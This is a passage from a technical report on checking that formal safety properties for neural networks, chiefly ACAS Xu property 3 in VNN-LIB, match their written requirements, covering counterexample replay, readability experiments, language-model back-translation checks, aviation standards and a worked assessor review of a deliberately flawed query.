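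(assert (and (<= 0.3 X3) (<= X3 0.5)))
(assert (or (< X3 0.275) (> X3 0.4583)))
```

A possible answer is 0.48, which the deployed constants convert to 1,178 feet per second. The opposite query might return 0.28, or 958 feet per second. The engineers can ask whether the property should cover each speed. The requirement covers speeds from 980 to 1,200 feet per second, which includes the first but not the second, so A is right about both.

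If B had worked from the English description and included headings on both sides of head-on, the solver might have returned −3.12 radians. Neither engineer would have made a typing mistake, and their disagreement would show that the requirement is ambiguous.

The solver can also compare output conditions by searching for five scores that count as a violation under one version but not the other. If one engineer writes `<` and the other writes `<=`, the solver returns scores that include a tie.

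Rounding can make the solver report real differences that are too small to matter. For example, one engineer might write −0.3035, which corresponds to 1,501.9 feet, and the other −0.303531, which corresponds to 1,500 feet. Asking the solver only for inputs that are at least, say, ten feet inside one region and outside the other avoids these reports.

For general programs, proving that two specifications are equivalent can be very hard. Yang and colleagues cite a success rate of 0.621 per cent on a benchmark that requires such proofs along with a correct program. Comparing two boxes only requires comparing ten pairs of numbers, and linear solvers can handle more complicated preconditions. The comparison would also be a quick way to check that a benchmark's VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0 files specify the same property.

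Re-encoding cannot reveal a mistake that both people make. If both copy the speed range from the Vehicle tutorial, their boxes will match even if the range is wrong. It helps if one of them takes the scaling constants from the deployed code and the other takes them from the training records.

### Replaying a counterexample

When a verifier returns sat, someone can run the network on its counterexample to check whether the violation is real. The annual competition does this automatically. In 2025, its organisers counted only the submitted input and recomputed every output. Kaulen and colleagues explain that they did so because some tools had omitted the outputs or given values that differed from those of the reference software, ONNX Runtime, and the rules were ambiguous about such cases.

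For a safety property, a replay should go further than the competition's, because it also has to test the preprocessing:

1. Check the physical values against the precondition.
2. Convert them with the deployed code and compare the result with the verifier's network input.
3. Run the deployed network.
4. Show an expert the encounter and the five scores, with the advisories named.

The counterexample in Vehicle's tutorial shows why the first two steps matter. Property 3 requires a heading of at least 3.10 radians, but the printed heading is 3.09999732192 radians, about 0.00015 degrees too low. Under a strict reading, the input is outside the precondition, so it doesn't show that the network violates the property.

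The verifier had probably found a point at 3.10 radians and 1,800 feet, and some program then rounded it before Vehicle converted it back. The rounding moved the distance inside its limit and the heading outside. Dividing the printed heading by the tutorial's range of 6.283184 gives exactly 0.49338, which is the required bound of 0.4933804 rounded to six decimal places. The printed distance of 1,799.988667 feet converts to exactly −0.298553, which is what 1,800 feet gives after the same rounding.

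One response is to accept inputs that fall outside a bound by no more than a small tolerance. But the same tolerance in network units corresponds to different physical amounts for different inputs. A tolerance of 0.0001 allows six feet of distance or 0.11 feet per second of ownship speed. Property 3's distance window is 0.005 wide, so adding 0.0001 at each end widens it by 4 per cent. The enlarged region may contain a violation when the original has none, which is why the 2026 competition stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs.

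A better repair is to move the heading back to 3.10 and run the network again. If "clear of conflict" still has the lowest score, the new input is a valid counterexample. If not, the violation occurred only because the earlier input was slightly outside the precondition. Tools could avoid the problem by printing enough digits to reproduce the input exactly.

Outputs near a limit are harder to check because rounding inside the network can change the result. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that divides x by |x| + 1. With exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In single precision, 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the deployed software, and a real counterexample may not be reproducible when another program computes the scores.

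The 2026 competition set a tolerance of 0.0001 on outputs and fixed the version of ONNX Runtime. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the version makes borderline results reproducible but that those results still depend on the software. For an aircraft developer, the software and hardware that will fly are a more natural reference. If the result on that system depends on the last few digits, the property probably needs a safety margin.

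The wrong speed range is a bigger problem in the tutorial's counterexample than the heading. Because of it, step 2 would compare 0.300 from the deployed code with 0.275 from the verifier, a difference too large for any reasonable rounding tolerance. The comparison therefore exposes the error even if the network gives the same advisory for both inputs.

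## Can people tell what a specification means by reading it?

Example tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, whereas a person reading the specification can in principle consider all of it. Advocates of formal languages often say that people can read them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked for evidence of this in papers from 2012 to 2022 about temporal logic, a family of languages for stating how a system should behave over time. It found 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable, but none of the 25 included a test in which other people were asked to interpret one.

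### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran the test themselves with 62 adults recruited from a general volunteer pool at MIT and from formal methods research groups. Each case showed a game board and a specification that limited how the blue agent could move. Blue wins by fetching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the stationary red agents. Participants had to decide whether *every* plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because a permitted plan could lose, or that it was invalid because no plan could meet it.

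Each participant judged 30 cases. Some specifications appeared as raw formulas, some as decision trees, and some as text, with the symbols translated into English and each condition on its own line.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would have scored 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

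The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with accuracy (0.28), but only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and those who knew formal methods were highly confident in both.

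The game was new to everyone, so an engineer who knows a system well might do better. Still, a bias towards approval is a serious problem in a reviewer, whose job is to find the exceptions.

### More time and automatic feedback

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) followed up in *STL* by testing whether people do better when they have to work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". One group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw paths that met the specification, either three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked whether each path met the specification.

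| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with automatic checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it rules out a large one. The scores are higher than in 2023 partly because someone guessing between two answers is right half the time.

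Finding three winning paths does not show that every path allowed by a specification wins. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They understood the constraints well enough to follow them but missed a path that met them and still lost. One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. A reviewer of a neural network property can similarly look for the worst network that would still pass.

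### What readers add to a formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied smaller tasks. They asked people to translate short formulas in linear temporal logic into English, and English sentences into formulas. The error rates were:

| Group | Reading a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

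Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later collected over 3,000 more responses in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Specialists at a symposium got 20 per cent of answers wrong when describing what a formula meant and 34 per cent wrong when writing one. Students who had learned only from a textbook got 48 and 66 per cent wrong. The groups answered different questions, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but every group found reading easier than writing. This is a good argument for having a second person read a specification, though even specialists misread some short formulas.

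In many errors, people assumed something that the formula left unstated. On its own, the formula "x" means that x holds now, but some readers took it to mean that x always holds. When writing formulas, people left out "always" because it seemed obvious. Others thought that "x until y" requires x to stop once y begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that targets these misconceptions.

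### Does this apply to neural network properties?

None of these experiments used neural network properties. Those properties have no "until" or "always", so mistakes about those words do not carry over. Property 3 is similar in size to the specifications in the 2023 experiment. By a rough count, its file contains 42 names, numbers and comparison signs, while those specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols. Property 3 has almost no nesting, which should make it easier to understand.

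VNN-LIB files omit three important facts: the assertions must all hold together, the verifier is looking for a single input, and the output lines describe a violation. People who misread temporal logic filled in a missing "always", and a reader of VNN-LIB can just as easily fill in "the network must", which reverses the property. Readers also have to handle negation, and Siu and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people took longer to process negative statements than positive ones.

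Reviewers of neural network specifications are probably biased towards approval too. A reviewer of property 3 might picture a typical head-on encounter, see that the bounds include it, and approve the file. To find the gap at a heading of −3.12 radians, the reviewer would have to look for an encounter that the property should cover but doesn't.

The experiments provide much less evidence about numbers. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, a page of the language's documentation, calls verifier queries "very difficult to write or read". It cites no experiment, but the difficulty is fairly obvious for normalised numbers. An aviation expert who can judge whether 1,500 feet is a sensible distance has no way to judge the same distance when it is normalised to −0.3035. Plain text didn't help people in the game, but converting the units could help a lot because it supplies information that the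 file lacks.

Familiar names can mislead readers. Siu and colleagues describe earlier work in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned real-world things. Someone who sees "intruder ahead" may assume the rest of the property from experience, so a readable version should keep the exact bounds next to the words.

### Property 3 as a file and as a table

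Here is property 3 as a VNN-LIB 1.0 query, without the lines that declare the variables:

```
(assert (>= X0 -0.303531))
(assert (<= X0 -0.298553))
(assert (>= X1 -0.009549))
(assert (<= X1 0.009549))
(assert (>= X2 0.493380))
(assert (<= X2 0.5))
(assert (>= X3 0.3))
(assert (<= X3 0.5))
(assert (>= X4 0.3))
(assert (<= X4 0.5))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
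```

A short program with the scaling constants and the names of the inputs and outputs could turn it into this:

| Input | Covered | Share of valid range | Examples just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 0.5% | 1,499 ft; 1,801 ft |
| Angle to intruder | −3.4° to 3.4° | 1.9% | −3.5°; 3.5° |
| Intruder's heading, relative to ownship's | 177.6° to 180° | 0.7% | 177.5°; −179.9° |
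| Ownship's speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 20% | 979 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 20% | 959 ft/s |

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sat | In at least one covered encounter, clear of conflict scores no higher than any other advisory |
| Unsat | In every covered encounter, at least one turn scores lower than clear of conflict |

The third column exposes many unit errors. If an author entered the angle in degrees, for example, the property would cover more than 100 per cent of the valid range. The last column follows Hurley and colleagues' suggestion that software should show reviewers edge cases automatically. An intruder with a relative heading of −179.9° is flying almost exactly head-on, and the table lists it as not covered. Printing both possible results saves the reader from reversing the output condition mentally.

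The same program could fill in a sentence with fixed wording:

> At least one turn must score lower than "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, at an angle of −3.4° to 3.4° and a relative heading of 177.6° to 180°, while the ownship flies at 980 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 960 to 1,200 feet per second.

Because the wording is fixed, a second program can turn the sentence back into bounds and compare them with the file, allowing for rounding. The generator should stop with an error if it has no phrase for a constraint, such as an "or" between two inputs, because skipping the constraint would make the sentence describe a different property.

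Siu and colleagues suggest countering the bias towards approval by asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is. A tool could show the real sentence next to one with an ownship speed of 952 to 1,154 feet per second and ask which matches the requirement. Nobody seems to have tried this with network properties.

### Where the renderer gets its input

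A readable version of a specification is evidence of what a verifier proved only if a program generated it from the query that the verifier received. Published tables of the ACAS Xu properties, for example, disagree about the intruder speed in property 4. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) lists the original range, while the table by MathWorks has a different one. Both tables are easy to read, but a reader can't tell from them which range a verifier checked.

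Displaying the Vehicle or CAISAR source doesn't solve this problem either, because the author wrote it before compilation. It cannot reveal a compiler bug, a query edited afterwards, or a query left over from an earlier version. The rendering should also identify the network. For a run on N(1,7), it could add "previous advisory: clear of conflict; 60 seconds to loss of vertical separation", and a reader might then notice that property 3 was never meant to apply to that network.

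Even a rendering of the right file can hide a mistake if it uses the author's own constants. The Vehicle tutorial's wrong speed range leads to bounds of 0.275 and 0.4583. Converting them back gives:

| Range used for the conversion | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100, from the network's own file | 952.5 ft/s | 1,154.2 ft/s |
| 1,200, from the specification | 980 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s |

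The second row looks correct because the conversion exactly reverses the author's error. A reviewer would see the intended numbers and approve a query that checks different ones. As with example tests, the constants have to come from the deployed code or the training records, and so do the units and output names. A renderer that copied the unit from the tutorial's comments would print "1,500 metres", and one that copied a wrong list of advisories would print a plausible sentence about the wrong turn.

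### Pictures of images and encounters

For an image property, a tool can convert the region back to pixel values and show the original image beside versions with every pixel as bright or as dark as the region allows. This often makes wrong normalisation constants obvious. In the earlier example with constants from another dataset, the picture looks washed out. But, as with speeds, the picture looks normal if the tool uses the author's constants to draw it.

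For small radii, a number such as "largest change to any pixel: 2 levels" works better than a picture, because nobody can see a change of two brightness levels out of 255. If the author had mistakenly applied the radius after normalisation, the line might read "0.5 levels", which would alert the reader.

For ACAS Xu, a natural picture is a map with the ownship in the middle. At each point, the tool runs the network for an intruder there and colours the point according to the advisory. It then outlines the region that the precondition covers. After a correct proof of property 3, no point inside the outline should have the colour for clear of conflict. If one does, the output condition may be reversed, or the map and the verifier may be using different networks.

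Large errors in scale would be easy to see on such a map. Bounds left in feet put the outline far off the edge, and bounds converted twice put it almost on top of the ownship. But the correct outline is only 300 feet deep and about 200 feet wide, on a map that extends 60,760 feet in every direction. It would be two or three pixels deep on a picture 1,000 pixels across, so the tool also needs a close-up.

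A map also varies only the intruder's position. The heading and the two speeds stay fixed, so several maps are needed to show their extremes. Each map also needs a small arrow on the intruder to show which way it is flying. The colours come from sample points, so a map can reveal a violation but cannot prove that there is none.

The evidence that pictures help is mostly anecdotal. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using STL Debugger, a program that plots what a formula means and generates examples, to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations. Its authors, who have backgrounds in logic, found the program useful for spotting gaps between what they had written and what they meant, but they did not compare it with working without the program.

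### Structured English and graphical editors

In NASA's requirements tool FRET, an engineer writes a requirement in FRETish, a restricted form of English with fixed places for the condition, component, timing and response, and the tool translates it into temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, explain that other programs can then check the result, for example to find out whether any system could meet the requirements. They add that engineers need training to write such structured sentences correctly.

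In a structured language, Property 3 could read roughly "whenever head_on, the network shall immediately satisfy turn_advised". This is clear and removes the ambiguity about negation, but someone still has to define `head_on`, and that definition contains all ten bounds. A structured language is most useful when the logic or timing is difficult, and a property of a single network evaluation has simple logic and no timing.

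Newcomb and Ochoa also describe nl2spec, a tool that uses a language model to translate ordinary English into temporal logic. It shows which phrase became which part of the formula, so the user can correct one part without starting again. A renderer for VNN-LIB could likewise link each phrase of its sentence to the line that produced it.

Graphical tools for neural networks mostly show the network rather than the specification. NeVerTools' *coconet guide* describes CoCoNet, from the group that proposed VNN-LIB, as a program for visualising, building and converting networks. Users can also add properties graphically and save them as VNN-LIB, which avoids some syntax errors. But a diagram of layers doesn't show whether a bound is in feet, and diagrams of the 45 ACAS Xu networks would all look the same. The project's repository, NeVerTools' *CoCoNet*, is now archived and read-only. *NeVer2*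 (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) presents a related program in which users arrange a network's layers on a canvas, then train and verify it.

### Asking a language model to translate the file back

Language models can also turn formal statements into prose, and *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a two-step version of this catches errors. One model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the original requirement. A second model, without seeing the formal statement, decides whether that English expresses the same guarantee as the requirement.

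In one example, a program was supposed to remove the first item from a list, but its specification had a wrong index and described removing the last item instead. The first model's output was "all elements except the last one", and the second model detected that this contradicted the requirement.

Amster and colleagues ran the procedure on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. In some pairs, they or earlier researchers had planted an error. In about a third, they had rewritten the statement without changing its meaning, so that a model could not succeed just by noticing edits. They scored each method by averaging the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected.

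| Method | Average score in the four languages |
|---|---|
| One model sees the requirement and the statement | 80% to 84% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83% to 89% |
| Two steps, with a blind translation | 88% to 93% |

The procedure worked best on Dafny specifications, where it missed about 5.5 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly disputed about 8 per cent of the faithful ones. All the faulty Dafny specifications passed verification. In other languages, the procedure wrongly disputed up to 22 per cent of the faithful specifications.

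The procedure caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty statements when Amster and colleagues showed the requirement to the first model, the translator, presumably because the model wrote what it expected to find. The second step matters less with better models. The strongest judge they tried scored 91 to 95 per cent in a single call, and with the list of rewrites it did about as well as a two-step version.

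The benchmark includes errors like those in property files, such as a changed number or a strict inequality in place of a non-strict one. Many of its other errors are easier to catch, particularly in two of the languages, where most faulty statements just negate the correct one. The scores therefore don't show how often the method would catch a speed range written as 1,200 instead of 1,100.

### How many warnings would be real?

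The usefulness of a warning depends on how common errors are. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share of rejections that are real errors:

> e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

where e is the share of statements that are faulty, m the share of faulty ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. With the Dafny rates above, m is 0.055 and f is 0.083:

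| Faulty specifications before the check | Warnings that are real | Faulty specifications among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.06% |

Most warnings would be worth investigating in first drafts, where IBM found that about a fifth of hardware formulas were vacuous. In a mature set of properties, most would be false alarms, and reviewers might start to ignore them. False alarms are already common with strong models. An automatic judge rejected 25 mathematical statements formalised by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review in *Beyond Compilation* classified only one of the 25 and three of the 29 as translation errors. Although the review misses about one error in six, nearly all the rejections were false alarms.

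### Errors that cancel out

Another check is to translate the English back into a formal statement and have a solver compare it with the original. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, did this with 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. According to a separate language model, the English was 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to differ in meaning from the original rule when the two formal versions disagreed as when they agreed. Amrollahi et al. treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient, because both versions can have the same wrong meaning.

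Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, estimate how often a round trip that starts from a formal statement would hide a bad translation. The model has to make a mistake in each direction, and the second mistake has to undo the first. If each direction is right 90 per cent of the time and a second mistake happens to undo the first in one case out of ten, the probability is

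> 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

This assumes that the two mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for VNN-LIB. Several published descriptions present a VNN-LIB file as the desired behaviour, and a model could have learned that reading. Given property 3, such a model would write that "clear of conflict" must have the lowest score. Asked to turn this sentence back into VNN-LIB, it would repeat the mistake and produce the original four comparisons. The solver would report a perfect match, although the sentence means the opposite of what the verifier proves.

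Ordinary translation has the same weakness. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on manuals for farm machinery, reviews research in which a bad translation looked perfect when translated back into the original language. In one study it cites, back-translation made 52 users more confident in their translations without making the translations better. But in another, back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality score did.

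Plain-language explanations of formal requirements also make people feel more certain. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), which derives software requirements from laws, practitioners' average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.29 to 4.17 after they read explanations, and their confidence in acting on the requirements rose from 2.44 to 3.42. The capture-the-flag experiment shows that such confidence can be a poor guide to actual understanding.

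Fixed rules can translate most network properties without a language model, converting a list of bounds and comparisons into a table or sentence and handling the negation the same way every time. A model might do worse on a well-known benchmark, because it could recognise property 3 and write the usual 980 to 1,200 feet per second even if the file contained something else. A model is better suited to comparing the translation with the original requirement, since requirements are written in ordinary prose. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a version of this check that compares the texts clause by clause in both directions. If a robustness file left out one class, the check would fail in only one direction, because everything in the translated sentence would appear in the requirement, but the requirement would include a class missing from the sentence.

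## What should an assessor ask for and check?

An assessor judges whether the evidence supports a safety claim, often independently of the developer. When the evidence includes a verifier's proof, the assessor must decide whether the proved property is the one the claim depends on. Current standards and guidance contain general rules for this but little about wrong scales, reversed output conditions or empty preconditions.

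### What standards and regulators require

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, is part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It requires a "domain", meaning a set of possible inputs, to have clearly defined attributes, and recommends bounding them. Anyone who claims that a network's output stays the same across a domain must state the input values, the output values and the expected property. A fair comparison of networks also needs the same domain for each. The 12 image networks that Shriver and colleagues tested would not meet that condition, because a radius of 0.008 meant two brightness levels for some and less than one for others.

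The standard's clauses on domains and stability do not mention normalisation. They define a domain as a set of inputs to the network, described by attributes of the environment. For ACAS Xu, the inputs are normalised numbers and the attributes are in feet and radians, so an author could reasonably put the bounds on either. The clauses also don't cover polarity, which is whether a file describes the required behaviour or its violation, or require a check that the domain contains at least one input. The standard also seems to have a statement about sensitivity reversed. It defines sensitivity as how much the output varies when the input changes, but then notes that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the change is informative.

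Aviation has had rules for formal methods for longer. In 2011 RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, published *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333) to accompany the main standard for aircraft software. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, members of the drafting group, had described the proposed text in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010). Under that text, when a developer translates a requirement into formal notation, a review or analysis should show that the result is a "conservative representation" of the original. This means that proving the formal statement must be enough to establish the requirement, so the formal version may be stricter than the original wording, but not weaker. Property 6's distance limit of 62,000 feet passes this test because it only adds encounters, but the Vehicle tutorial's speed range fails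 because it leaves out the fastest 46 feet per second.

Under the same proposal, developers must resolve any inconsistency among formal statements before they continue the analysis. To find a vacuous property, the assessor has to apply this rule to the precondition alone. Checking the whole property "if P then Q" would miss the problem, because it is consistent even when P is impossible. Checking the assertions in a VNN-LIB file together with the network doesn't work either, because they are supposed to contradict each other.

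The proposal also asks for completeness, which means a required output for every input condition. A developer who cannot show this has to measure structural coverage instead, which means checking that tests exercise every part of the code. The developer of ACAS Xu would need that fallback, because the ten properties cover only a small share of encounters on most of its 45 networks. But structural coverage is of little use for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

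None of Brown and colleagues' nine review items mentions normalisation, polarity or vacuity, though the rule about conservative representation would cover the first two if reviewers applied it carefully. This family of standards is also limited in scope. The slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) describe the older DO-178B as addressing verification but not validation. System requirements come from outside, so someone else has to judge whether they are the right ones.

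The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has published guidance on machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies, developers must document any transformation between the training environment and the aircraft and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. They must also review the assurance evidence again if the platform on which the network runs changes. Both rules help guard against a faulty conversion to ONNX or a stale network file. EASA is still exploring formal methods as a way to show compliance, and their account includes no rule for writing or reviewing a property. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards domain-specific requirements.

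The US regulator, the FAA, works case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a method of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the FAA wants evidence about the deployed system and worries that the planned international standard focuses too much on the development process. That worry is sensible for specification errors, because a developer can follow a good process and still type 1,200 instead of 1,100.

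SAE International and EUROCAE are writing that planned standard together, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively, and it is late. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give a target of June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a supporting document on use cases due in June 2027. The slides mention about 1,800 comments from the first ballot, and EUROCAE also invited public comments in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

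The 2025 draft treats a model and the data processing needed to run it as a single unit for assurance, which would bring the normalisation code into the assessment. Someone would still have to compare that code with the bounds in the property file, and the slides don't mention this comparison, polarity or vacuity. The first issue will cover only networks that stop learning before deployment, and only assurance levels C and below, where A is the most critical. Collision avoidance may well need a higher level.

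### What evidence to request

Since the standards leave these details open, the assessor has to ask for them.

| Evidence | Use |
|---|---|
| The requirement in words, with a list of the networks it covers | Writing test cases before opening the property file |
| The exact query and network files, with their hashes | Confirming that the verifier, the tests and the aircraft use the same files |
| The command and complete output of every run | Seeing which network went with which query, and the original sat or unsat |
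| The deployed preprocessing code, its constants and the order of inputs and outputs | Converting the bounds and naming the scores |
| Versions of VNN-LIB, ONNX and the verifier, with the verifier's settings | Reading the files the way the verifier did, and repeating the run |
| Results of example tests and vacuity checks, including failures | Finding out what the developer has already tested |
| The script or high-level specification that produced the query | Regenerating the file and comparing it |

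A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not that either is the right one, so the assessor also has to compare the network's hash with the record of what the developer installed on the aircraft.

The command matters because nothing else links a query to its network. Roy and colleagues explain that a VNN-LIB 2.0 query deliberately does not refer to a particular ONNX file, so that developers can re-export a network without rewriting its queries. They also note that people sometimes leave out the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions. For VNN-LIB 1.0, this omission can change the meaning of a file because solver developers implemented incompatible variants. The ONNX version that matters is the "opset" number, which identifies the set of operation definitions that the network uses. The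 network file contains this number, so the file's hash covers it too.

The assessor should also ask what changed after each sat result. If somebody narrowed a bound and the next run returned unsat, the change may have corrected a mistake or hidden a real violation. The developer needs a written reason for the change from someone who knows the aircraft.

### Reviewing a file with four errors

Suppose a developer claims that property 3 holds on N(1,6), the network for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and 40 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The verifier's log shows "unsat" and gives the network as ACASXU_run2a_1_7_batch_2000.onnx. Without the lines that declare the variables, the query is:

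```
; property 3: intruder ahead and closing
(assert (>= X0 -0.303531))
(assert (<= X0 -0.298553))
(assert (>= X1 -0.009549))
(assert (<= X1 0.009549))
(assert (>= X2 0.5))
(assert (<= X2 0.493380))
(assert (>= X3 0.275))
(assert (<= X3 0.458333))
(assert (>= X4 0.3))
(assert (<= X4 0.5))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (>= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

This invented example has four planted errors, three in the query and one in the log. Every line is valid VNN-LIB, so a parser accepts the file.

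The easiest check is to compare the files with the claim. The claim is about N(1,6), but the file listed in the log is for N(1,7), and the hashes of the two networks differ. Katz and colleagues left N(1,7) out of property 3. This check doesn't use the query, so a mistake in the query can't hide the wrong network.

Next, a script compares the lower and upper bound of each input. The heading, X2, has to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.49338. No value can satisfy both, so the unsat in the log is vacuous. Somebody swapped the two bounds. The remaining quick checks still work because they examine other parts of the file, so they are worth running before sending it back.

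The assessor then converts the bounds to physical units with the constants from the deployed code, which in this example match those listed in DNNV. The converted bounds on the distance, the angle and the intruder's speed agree with the requirement. The bounds on the ownship's speed are 952.5 to 1,154.2 feet per second instead of 980 to 1,200, because the developer made the same conversion mistake that appears in the Vehicle tutorial.

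The assessor checks the output condition with a few sets of example scores, listed here in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. With scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the network advises clear of conflict, which should count as a violation. It doesn't, because the file's third comparison, with strong left, is reversed and requires 10 to be at least 40. With scores of 20, 30, 40, 10 and 50, the network advises a strong left turn, which is acceptable, but it counts as a violation because the scores meet all four comparisons.

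So the assessor can find all four errors without running a verifier. This works because each check looks at one part of the evidence by itself. Tests that use several parts together are still worth running, but here some errors hide others:

| Check, roughly in order of cost | Wrong network | Empty heading interval | Wrong speed range | Reversed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare names and hashes | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
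| Compare lower and upper bounds | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Convert bounds with deployed constants | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |
| Try example scores | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Try example encounters | Missed | Found | Clear only after the heading is repaired | Missed |
| Verify five constant stand-in networks | Missed | Found | Missed | Clear only after the heading is repaired |
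| Verify the network in the log | Found only after the heading and comparison are repaired | Missed | Missed | May be missed |

The property should not cover the example encounter with the ownship at 960 feet per second. This test passes on the submitted file because the file covers nothing. Once the developer repairs the heading, the test fails, because 960 becomes 0.282, which lies inside the wrong speed range. The repair has exposed this second error, although the new failure may make the repair itself look wrong.

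Each stand-in network gives one advisory a score of −1 and the other four a score of 0, whatever the input. The network that always advises clear of conflict should fail, but it passes on the submitted file. Correcting the heading doesn't change this result, because the reversed comparison now makes the network pass. A developer who looked only at that result might think the correction had done nothing. But the network that always advises strong left now fails when it should pass, which points to the comparison with strong left.

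The real network is the most confusing test of all. If the assessor had skipped the file names and run the verifier after each repair, the verdicts would have been:

| Repaired so far | Network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | N(1,7) | Unsat, because no heading meets the bounds |
| Heading | N(1,7) | Sat if strong left ever scores lowest with clear of conflict second; otherwise unsat, apart from ties |
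| Heading and comparison | N(1,7) | Sat, since the Vehicle tutorial reports a counterexample with these speeds |
| Heading, comparison and speed | N(1,7) | Sat, as MathWorks found |
| All four | N(1,6) | Unsat, as Katz and colleagues proved |

An assessor who stopped at the fourth row would have a correct query and a real counterexample, but might send the network back for retraining because of an encounter that the claim doesn't cover. The last row has the same verdict as the first, so the developer could fairly say that the original result was right, even though the first run was no evidence for it.

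The developer should repair the file, so that the assessor can check the repair independently. The developer submits new files with new hashes, and the assessor repeats every check, including the ones that passed. The assessor also runs N(1,6) from the corrected file on one encounter from the region and shows the five scores to an expert.

The corrected file still leaves one finding open. It faithfully copies the 2017 definition, so it leaves out head-on intruders with negative headings and isn't a conservative representation by the test that Brown and colleagues describe. To close the finding, either the developer adds a second box for negative headings and reruns the verifier, or the owner of the requirement changes the wording and explains why negative headings don't matter.

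### Who should do the review?

The review needs an aviation expert and an expert on the verifier. The aviation expert decides which encounters the requirement covers and which advisories are acceptable, preferably before seeing the file, and doesn't need to know what unsat means. The verifier expert needs to know that all the assertions must hold at once, that the file describes a violation of the requirement, and how the verifier treats rounding. An engineer who maintains the flight software may have to supply the constants, since the other two may not know where to find them.

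One person could do all of this for a property with five inputs. But someone who misreads "relative heading" will bring the same misunderstanding to labeling the test encounters and checking the bounds, so the labels and the bounds check will agree despite the error.

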